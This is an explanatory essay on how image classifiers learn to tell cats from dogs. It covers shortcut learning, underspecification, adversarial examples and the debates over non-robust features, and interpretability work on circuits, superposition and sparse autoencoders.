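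The recordings show where in the brain a category appears and how quickly, with cells beginning to distinguish cats from dogs about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. They don't show how the brain gets from the picture to the category. *Visual categorization and the primate prefrontal cortex* (Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 2002) reported that behavioural tests and eye movements suggested the monkeys attended to several features of the pictures. Individual cells are also hard to label. Cromer, Roy and Miller trained monkeys to separate sports cars from sedans as well as cats from dogs, and found that many cells reflected both distinctions, so calling one a "cat cell" would leave out its response to cars (*Representation of Multiple, Independent Categories in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, 2010).

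### Why there may be no short description

The experiments on infants and monkeys show learning without a stated rule, but they don't explain why the rule should be hard to state. To explain this difficulty, Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and calculation, so they have a complete description of the network, yet nobody feels that they understand how it decides between a cat and a dog.

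Lillicrap and Kording think that people meaningfully understand something only when they have a compact description of it. Whether one exists depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. No one knows a short list of rules that does the same for Go, and people have written instructional books on the game for a very long time without capturing perfect play. Useful rules for Go are "heavy-tailed", meaning that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still hold a lot of information about how to play better.

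They illustrate this by counting possible games of Go. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each, there are 100^800 = 10^1,600 possible games. A fact that eliminates half of them still leaves 5 × 10^1,599, and even a hundred more facts of the same kind would hardly help.

Telling cats from dogs seems to have a heavy tail too. A written rule would need clauses about ears and muzzles, then more for exceptions like the Scottish Fold and the sleeping cat, and each extra clause would cover fewer photographs than the one before.

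Lillicrap and Kording attribute the tail to what the network has to learn about the world. In their example, adults know that balloons can be rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies any of this, and nobody is born knowing it. People have similar knowledge of tens of thousands of other kinds of object. A system that recognises objects as well as people do has to store a great many such facts, and because the facts don't follow from one another, nothing much shorter can replace them. Lillicrap and Kording add that researchers have not readily compressed networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, still far too many for anyone to read as a rule.

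So they recommend understanding a network through the architecture (how its units connect), objective (the loss that training reduces), learning procedure and data source that people chose for it. The first three fit into a few equations and a few pages of code. Someone who knows them can change one and build a different network, whereas trained weights are of little use outside the task they already perform. They suggest that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

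The infant experiments are a small success for this approach. French and colleagues used a simple model of learning to predict how changing the photographs would change infants' categories, without having to describe any connections in the infants' brains.

Physicists can predict a lot about a balloon from its temperature and pressure, without tracking every atom inside. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar middle level of description for brains, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of everything since birth. The weights in a trained network seem to be much like brain cells in these respects.

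### How much follows from the argument

A game can have a short winning strategy even if it can be played out in an enormous number of ways. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With a hundred heaps of a million counters each, there are far more than 10^1,600 possible games, but the winning strategy is just to write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of 1s in every column. The better evidence that Go has no short list of rules is that so many people have looked for one and failed. Hinton's argument about pedestrians rests on the same kind of evidence. Such failures are a good reason to expect that no short rule exists, but they don't prove it, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find a compact description of a network trained on ImageNet.

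The length of a rule also depends on the vocabulary available. Freedman and colleagues could state their rule in a few words, "more than half cat", because their software recorded the proportions, whereas the monkeys saw only the pictures. Bier and colleagues report a similar effect in people, who were best at working out what distinguished two groups of shapes when they already had words for the answer. More than 95% succeeded when the answer was triangles against circles, and 76% when it was threes against fours. Only 36% succeeded when the shapes in one group narrowed in the middle, a simple geometrical property. A network's rule could be enormously long in terms of pixels but much shorter in terms that nobody has yet defined.

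Lillicrap and Kording set a high standard for such a vocabulary: a useful one would let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it. A description can fall far short of that and still be useful. Suppose an engineer discovers only that a classifier is more likely to answer "dog" when the photograph contains a lead. That description omits nearly everything the network does and could never replace it, but users would know that the classifier might mislabel a cat on a lead. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model of human eye movements could help to predict them. Researchers can also measure how much of a network's behaviour a short description reproduces.

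Their argument is also strongest for systems with broad abilities. A network that only separates cats from dogs doesn't need any information about balloons. Parkhi and colleagues' linear rule used only two numbers per photograph, but each number came from a face detector with many learned parts. Telling cats from dogs may therefore be closer to tic-tac-toe than human vision as a whole is, but still require far more than three rules.

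Even if the rule can't be shortened, it may be unsound. A network learns accidents of how people took its training photographs as well as real facts about cats, and both lengthen the rule. Knowing how engineers trained a network also doesn't settle what it learned, because its arbitrary starting weights matter too. Explaining why it classified a particular cat as a dog therefore requires knowledge of the network itself, not just of its training.

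### Trusting a judge who cannot explain

People often rely on each other's unexplained judgements, but one objection to relying on a network's in the same way is that the reasons for trusting people don't carry over. When a veterinarian recognises a cat at a glance, other people can usually guess which pictures would confuse the veterinarian, because their eyes and brains are similar. They have also seen people recognise animals all their lives, in all kinds of light and weather. Neither reason applies to a network. Bier and colleagues note that image classifiers sometimes make mistakes that would seem obviously or even hilariously wrong to an untrained person, such as taking a turtle for a rifle.

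Biology explains less of this agreement than it first seems to. French and colleagues showed their two new sets of photographs to ten adults, who sorted each set of 36 into cats and dogs with at most one mistake each. Infants have human brains too, but after seeing the varied cats they showed no reliable sign of excluding dogs. Freedman and colleagues trained a monkey, another primate, to group cheetahs with dobermans. Similar experience probably explains much of the agreement among adults. Networks differ in this respect, because people encounter cats as moving, three-dimensional animals they can interact with, while a computer may get only flat pictures, as Bier and colleagues point out.

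The other half of the objection, about track records, has a better reply. A tester can run a network on 10,000 labelled photographs in an afternoon, more than anyone would ask of a veterinarian, and can repeat the test after changing one detail. People also trust some judges whose senses differ greatly from their own. Customs officers can't smell what a drug-detection dog smells or ask it to explain its judgment, so they rely on tests of the dog.

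The value of a test record depends on the test conditions. A detection dog can learn to respond to small movements that its handler makes near the hidden drugs. Its record will look excellent as long as the handler knows where the drugs are, and the problem will appear only when the dog works with a handler who doesn't know.

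## The view that networks learn cues that only accompany the category

A horse called Hans became famous for seeming to understand human language. Like the detection dog, he was responding to people, in his case to subtle expressions on the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, explains that machine-learning researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for a system that solves its task with a cue nobody intended it to use.

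Some researchers think image classifiers often rely on cues that only accompany the category, and that high test scores don't reveal this. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world ones.

One demonstration used a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched the category, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had learned to classify the shapes by position. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the original test, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing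 in the training pictures favours shape over position or size, although people expect the rule to be about shape.

An ordinary test catches overfitting, where a rule fits the training pictures but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut passes that test and fails only when the pictures differ systematically from the training pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule depends on who is judging. A spammer attacking a CAPTCHA could use any rule that works on that site's photographs, but a shelter that wants to sort next year's photographs needs a rule that works on those too.

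### Why training permits shortcuts

The loss depends only on the network's answers, so any cue that improves the answers lowers it. Suppose a single neuron has two inputs, one for how pointed the ears are and one that is 1 if the picture contains a sofa and 0 if it doesn't. Half the training photographs show cats. The ear measurement averages 0.8 for cats and 0.5 for dogs, and a sofa appears in 80% of the cat photographs and 10% of the dog photographs. At the start, every photograph gets a probability of 0.5. Averaging the gradient (p − y)·x over all the photographs then gives minus a quarter of the difference between the cat average and the dog average:

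- Ears: −(0.8 − 0.5)/4 = −0.075
- Sofa: −(0.8 − 0.1)/4 = −0.175

The first training step raises the sofa's weight more than twice as much as the ears' weight. The formula has no term for whether an input describes the animal or the furniture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

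Many of these cues come from real relationships in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, as well as one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because most of the new cows will also be standing on grass. The network's design can sometimes help. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture.

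Sometimes a network has to use the unwanted cue to get the best possible test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) discusses a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so the ink adds information. But the network is meant to help doctors reach that judgement, before they have drawn any marks.

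### Many rules that fit the same photographs

D'Amour and colleagues argue that cases like the ink marks are only part of the problem. A photograph of a cat usually contains plenty of evidence that the animal is a cat, so a sound rule could score as well as an unsound one, and nothing in training favors either one. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers with equally good test scores.

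One of their examples comes from epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. If the rate is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. A forecaster with only the early data will get one answer or the other depending on arbitrary details of the fitting procedure.

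To look for the same effect in image networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. The researchers also adapted BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, to ImageNet 30 times. They then tested both groups on two kinds of unfamiliar picture: ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, such as heavy pixelation, and photographs from ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions.

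| Measurement | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Standard deviation of that accuracy between copies | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Average accuracy on heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Standard deviation of that accuracy between copies | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| How often two copies disagree on ImageNet (ObjectNet's categories only) | 24.5% | 9.4% |
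| How often two copies disagree on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The disagreement figures are striking but hard to interpret, because ResNet-50 gets only about 26% of ObjectNet right, and two networks that are both wrong can easily be wrong in different ways. The pixelated pictures are better evidence. Copies that scored almost the same on the ordinary test differed by several points on the pixelated pictures, and their ordinary scores did not reliably predict which would do better.

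This matters for the shelter that buys new cameras. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Comparing the copies on familiar cameras would have given a buyer little basis for choosing between them.

These experiments show that the copies learned different rules. They don't identify the cues in those rules, so they can't show that any copy used something like the sofa. Researchers have identified such cues in individual cases.

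### Sorting cats from dogs by file size

The photographs in the Asirra test carried a cue that no visitor to the website could have seen. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues took 24,998 of the pictures and ignored what they showed. They measured only the files, including each file's size, how evenly it used the 256 possible byte values, and the average of its bytes. From these measurements, a standard program produced a decision tree with a single question:

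- If the file is 32,137 bytes or smaller, answer "cat".
- If it is larger, answer "dog".

This rule was right 57.8% of the time. Half the pictures were in each category, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and with this many pictures it would rarely differ from that by even one percentage point. The rule also did slightly better than the colour classifier that Asirra's designers had tried. A program using the rule would pass the twelve-photograph test about once in 720 attempts, compared with once in 4,096 for guessing.

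A JPEG file grows with the number of pixels and the amount of fine detail, so the dog files may have been larger because people photographed dogs outdoors more often, against grass and leaves. This is only a guess, but the rule works whatever the cause of the size difference.

Making all the files the same size would not fix the problem, because other properties carried some of the same information. When Hernandez-Castro and colleagues removed file size from the measurements, a larger decision tree still got 56.9% right. Without the measure of how evenly the bytes were distributed, accuracy was still 54.2%. The researchers concluded that there was no easy repair. They had much more success against HumanAuth, another picture-based CAPTCHA, which their method passed 92% of the time according to the survey *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021).

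The file-size rule is a shortcut that involves no property of either animal, and it would stop working if Petfinder saved its pictures at a different quality. It shows that a collection of pet photographs can contain cues that its makers never noticed, and a network trained on such photographs can use any traces of those cues in the pixels. But the rule is weak, and a decision tree found it, so it doesn't show that the networks with 98% accuracy used anything similar.

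### A horse detector that relied on a source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a much stronger shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches from across a picture. Both scored well on categories such as horses and cars.

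The researchers then used a method that divides a classifier's entire score among the pixels. In horse photographs, the deep network's largest shares fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often fell on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag there naming the picture's source. Photographs in other categories generally lacked this tag. The researchers could not have detected this reliance on the tag from test accuracy because the horse photographs in the test set had the tags too.

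A map of pixel shares could be misleading, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier could no longer recognise the horse, while the deep network's answer barely changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These results are much better evidence than the map alone that the tag was producing the Fisher vector classifier's answer.

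Still, the tag can't explain all of the classifier's performance on horses, because four-fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one. A program that grouped similar maps found that the classifier also responded to horses with riders and to the wooden hurdles used in show jumping. The classifier had learned to use part of the horse itself, along with the horse's usual surroundings and a tag that happened to be in some of the photographs.

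The deep network had its own shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. It needed square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of photographs that weren't square. The filling around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps themselves and found it only with the grouping program. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

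### Adversarial examples

People can see a source tag once someone points it out. Other cues are so faint that people may not notice them even when comparing two versions of a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier change its answer, while people still see the same thing.

The effect is easiest to explain for a rule that adds up weighted pixel values. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total change is

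ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

The average Asirra photograph has about 436,000 pixel values. Suppose every weight is 0.001 or −0.001, and ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Changing one pixel value by ε changes the score by only about 0.000004, but together the changes add up to 1.7. That is enough to move a dog's score from −1 (a 27% probability of being a cat) to 0.7 (67%). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.003. This is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on a much less noticeable pattern designed to fool it.

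A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but for small enough changes its score behaves almost like one:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g1·δ1 + g2·δ2 + … + gn·δn

Here δ is the list of changes to the pixels, and each g measures how fast the score rises with one pixel value. Backpropagation can calculate the g values just as it calculates the gradient for the weights. The attacker changes the pixels slightly, recalculates the g values and repeats, keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

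Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed that this nearly linear behaviour is largely responsible for adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues reply that it can't be the full explanation, since some adversarial examples work where the linear approximation fails, and networks that behave less linearly haven't proved more robust. The linearity argument also doesn't explain why training gives the network these sensitivities.

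Ilyas and colleagues tested the attacks on an ordinary network using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories that include cats and dogs. They measured the size of an alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The network got 95.3% of the unaltered pictures right, 4.5% when the attacker could make changes of size 0.25, and none at size 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, a change of size 0.5 is only about two brightness steps per value.

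The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks the training pictures at every step and trains the network on the altered versions. A network trained this way got 70.9% right under attacks of size 0.5, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 90.8%. It may have fallen because the defence prevents the network from using faint but informative cues.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

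Ilyas and colleagues argue that such cues exist. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the photographs is positive, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each photograph. Suppose those changes can shift a feature by up to 0.1. A feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs remains useful. One that equals 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs predicts the label just as well in unaltered photographs, but the attacker can reverse its sign. They call such features non-robust.

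Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn to recognise ordinary pictures from non-robust features alone. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a new category for each training picture. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
3. Alter the picture very slightly so that the trained network's answer moves to the new category. People still see a dog.
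4. Change the label to match, so the picture of a dog now has the label "cat".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

To a person, the labels in the new network's training set look wrong. In one version, the new category was chosen at random, so the visible features of a picture are almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, every category had a fixed replacement, such as the next one on the list, so a network that learned the visible features would mislabel ordinary pictures and score close to zero.

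| What the network learned from | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from nine ImageNet animal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so both results there are far above chance. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 categories that make up the nine groups are breeds of dog, so a program that always answered "dog" could get about 58%. The new labels wouldn't train a network to do that, but CIFAR-10 is still the clearer test.

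The new network's training data contained no correctly labelled cats, so it must have learned about cats from the alterations. What it learned also worked on unaltered photographs, so ordinary photographs of cats contain patterns that predict the label "cat" but that people don't notice. On this account, an adversarial example is a picture of one category with the pattern of another added, and the network responds to that pattern, which is usually a reliable cue.

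This explanation also accounts for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to mislead others. Separately trained networks learn from similar data, so they can pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with fixed labels. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also misled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

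It is debatable whether a pattern like this is a shortcut. It works on new photographs from the same source, and it comes from the photographs rather than from chance in training. But it may have as little to do with being a cat as the file size did, and a tiny change to the image can reverse it. The experiment doesn't show what produces the patterns, so they could come from fine details of fur or from the way people took and compressed the pictures.

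### Disputes over what the network learned

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the random-label result. Altering a picture toward "cat" might also make it very slightly more cat-like in ways people can see, and a new network could learn from that. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures after training on the random-label set, so visible cues explain part of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-label set, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. The fixed-label result of 43.7%, though lower, is therefore better evidence for patterns that people miss.

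Nakkiran (2019) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He altered pictures to mislead one network while keeping ten others correct. The alterations misled their target more than 98% of the time, but a freshly trained network less than 2% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these pictures, the new network got only 2.8% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 33.2% with the standard kind of attack. So some adversarial examples contain nothing useful about the new category and only exploit quirks of one trained network.

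Nakkiran also showed how such quirks can arise. He generated pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white and mislabeled 10% of them. The two kinds differ so much in brightness that a very robust rule can tell them apart. But once a network had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test picture.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. They say they claimed only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features for the problem to persist after engineers fix the quirks, not that all of them do. They add that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which fits their explanation of transfer. The exchange shows that both kinds of adversarial example exist and that the standard method of attack tends to find the kind with useful patterns.

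Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute what counts as a "useful" feature. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they argue that a real feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They used another method from the 2019 paper to build pictures containing mainly the features that a chosen network uses. They took non-robust features from an ordinary network and robust features from an adversarially trained one. They then trained new networks on these pictures, some with labels and some without, for example by learning to remove noise from a picture.

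Li and colleagues reported each result as a share of the accuracy that the same method reached with natural pictures. For non-robust features on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, training with labels gave 64.5%, but learning to remove noise gave only 14.1%. For robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

Both these features and the robust features came from a network trained with labels, yet the robust features worked well with both methods. That origin alone therefore doesn't seem enough to explain why these features suit other networks trained with labels. The result counts against treating the hidden patterns as equal to ears and fur, but it doesn't overturn the 2019 finding, because a pattern such as a source tag can predict a label in new photographs and still be little help in reconstructing a picture.

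### Alterations that influence people

People are somewhat sensitive to these patterns, although the argument so far has assumed they are not. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures in ways that misled many different vision networks, then showed them to people who had very little time to look. The alterations influenced the categories people chose.

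Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) tested under controlled conditions whether adversarial alterations influence people's judgements, and Google DeepMind (2024) reports that they systematically did. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the research, the speaker puts the effect at only about 2 to 3% for alterations of size 2, presumably two brightness steps, and says that it grows with larger alterations. By comparison, attacks on a network often succeed more than 99% of the time.

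Another kind of study asked people to guess which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. People guessed well above chance for most of the images, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). This is weaker evidence of shared perception, because people can work out how a computer might mislabel an image without seeing it that way themselves.

The perception experiments used alterations that fooled several networks at once, so the alterations probably contained the shared patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, with few of the quirks that Nakkiran isolated. People seem to pick up a little of the same information without being aware of it, which makes it harder to dismiss all the hidden patterns as noise. The networks' reliance on these patterns is still no safer, because alterations that slightly bias people's judgments almost always cause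 networks to err.

### Newer explanations

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction from the 2019 exchange between adversarial examples that use non-robust features and "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. A single robustness score could combine the two, even though replacing the weights might remove a blind spot but would probably not change non-robust features, which are patterns in the data.

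Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples result from how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so several features share the same units and overlap. If the features for fur, grass and whiskers overlap, slight changes to many of them can add up to a strong false signal for something else. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a similar idea with synthetic toy models and public datasets.

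In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed the network's robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, they report only that adversarial training changes superposition, which leaves open whether reducing superposition would make a real network more robust. ResNet18 is also small by current standards, so the result is limited evidence about the systems that now score above 98% on pet breeds.

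The cause affects how much of a network's rule people could understand. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A faithful explanation of why the network answered "cat" would have to include patterns that people have no words for. If overlapping storage causes much of the problem, however, researchers might be able to separate the features and find that more of them make sense.

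## The view that the rule can be read from the trained network

Some researchers think people can study a trained neural network and work out the rule it uses. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, makes this case in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He points out that nobody can directly write a program that classifies images, but people can train a network that does, and he wants to know how the network does it. He says that if an alien organism with the same abilities landed on Earth, biologists would fight for the right to study it, and that if someone had found such a program on the internet in 2012, everyone would have rushed to reverse-engineer it.

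Networks are much easier to experiment on than organisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part of the network whenever they like. They also set the demanding standard that an explanation should follow the same steps as the network, because two programs can give the same answers by different means, as Golle's classifier and Parkhi and colleagues' face model often would.

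This approach can succeed only if people can understand the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that they can, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument that the rule has no short description gives some reason to doubt it. The best evidence comes from the parts of networks that people have tried to read.

### The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines circuits in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A circuit is a small group of features and the weights that connect them. Activity in one unit excites a later unit if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Someone who knows what both units respond to can therefore read the weight as a step in a procedure.

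Their simplest example is a unit that responds to curves. A five-by-five grid of weights connects it to a cruder curve detector in an earlier layer. The large positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are small or negative. The later unit is therefore most active when the earlier detector detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Curves that bend the opposite way inhibit it.

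The dog-head circuit works on the same principle but spans four layers. The network has many units for dogs because ImageNet includes so many breeds. Some respond to left-facing heads and others to right-facing ones. These units form two mirrored pathways through three layers, and the pathways inhibit each other at each step. Units in the next layer take input from both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

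A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what the inhibition adds. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one. Each pathway subtracts the other's evidence from its own and replaces a negative result with zero, and the final unit adds the two results:

head = rectifier(l − r) + rectifier(r − l)

If l is 1 and r is 0.2, the final unit gets 0.8 + 0 = 0.8. A head facing the other way swaps l and r, so the total is still 0.8. But a jumble of eyes, fur and snout that gives equal evidence for both directions gets 0 + 0 = 0. A simpler circuit that added l and r would respond most strongly to the jumble.

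The positions of the weights also make sense. Units that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Where the two pathways join, the positive weights extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads end up at the same point.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement, since ignoring the positions of the eyes, fur and snout would have been much easier. This is some evidence against the idea that the network recognises dogs only by fur texture, because a texture detector would gain little from separate pathways for left and right. Eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections.

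### How the researchers checked their reading

For the unit that responds to dog heads in any orientation, Olah and colleagues used three main kinds of evidence.

- **Feature visualisation.** A computer alters a picture to make the unit as active as possible, using the same steps as an adversarial attack but without a limit on the total change. Everything the process adds to the picture is there because it raises the unit's activity. For this unit, the result had an impossible geometry but was clearly dog-like.
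- **Dataset examples.** The researchers collected the ImageNet photographs that made the unit most active. These show how the unit behaves on real pictures, and might reveal a second kind of object that also activates it.
- **Weights.** The researchers traced which earlier units excite or inhibit the unit, and where in the picture they do so.

A more direct test is to edit the circuit and see whether the network fails in the expected way. Olah has since reported one such edit, in which the network misclassified animals facing right after the unit for right-facing heads with necks was removed.

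The curve detectors passed a stricter test. The researchers set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the original, and it behaved much like the trained detectors. They also tested the detectors on artificial curves, rotated photographs to see whether different detectors responded as the angle changed, and checked that later units used the curve detectors to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. They accept that some rare input could still activate the units for another reason.

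Olah's main worry in the 80,000 Hours interview was scale. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions. Repeated patterns could reduce the work. For example, the curve detectors for different orientations use rotated versions of the same weights, so a researcher who understands one largely understands them all. It would also help if different networks learned the same circuits. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for this, mostly from finding curve detectors in four networks.

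### A unit for cat faces, cat legs and cars

Many units in InceptionV1 have more than one meaning. One of them, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the unit isn't detecting a subtle property that they share.

Units with several meanings make weights much harder to read. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which a researcher cannot examine separately.

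Olah and colleagues found a clue to how such units arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top. The next layer has no car unit, and the information about cars is spread over several units that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. Presumably the network mixes these features because doing so takes fewer units.

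They call this superposition. It depends on treating a feature as a direction, which means a particular combination of activity across several units. A small example shows how four units, A to D, can hold six features, each of which is either present or absent:

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat legs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Front of a car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
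| Dog snout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Window | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who studied only unit A would find that, like unit 4e:55, it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. But the next layer can recover each feature by adding the activity of its two units, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with zero. If the picture contains only a cat face, A and B are both at 1, so the cat face gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and every other feature gets 0.

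The scheme fails when certain features appear together. A dog in front of a car activates all four units, so all six features get a value of 1, including the cat face. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and Olah and colleagues make the same point about dogs and cars in InceptionV1. A network using this scheme can represent many more features than it has units, since 100 units form 4,950 different pairs. More generally, n units allow only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

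### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

In the example, a reader with the table could look up the combination (1, 1, 0, 0) and find "cat face". A real network has no such table, so researchers try to reconstruct one by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activity on many pictures.

Unlike the narrow autoencoder that Mareschal and colleagues used to model infants, a sparse autoencoder usually has many more items in its middle than the layer it describes, but training keeps most of them at or near zero for any one input. It has two parts. Let x be the list of activities in one layer of the original network. The encoder turns x into a longer list z:

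z = rectifier(W·x + b)

Here W is a grid of weights and b is a list of biases. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up fixed directions d1, d2 and so on, each multiplied by the matching number in z:

x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm + c

Each direction is one entry in the dictionary, a list of numbers with one for each unit in the original layer. It stays the same for every picture. The number z1 is how active the first entry is for a particular input, and c is another list of biases. People name the entries after the autoencoder is trained, by looking at the pictures that activate each one most.

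Training adjusts all these weights and directions to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + … + zm)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activities. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activity of the entries and is weighted by λ, a number the programmer chooses. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that the penalty makes entries compete, because an entry's activity has to reduce the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

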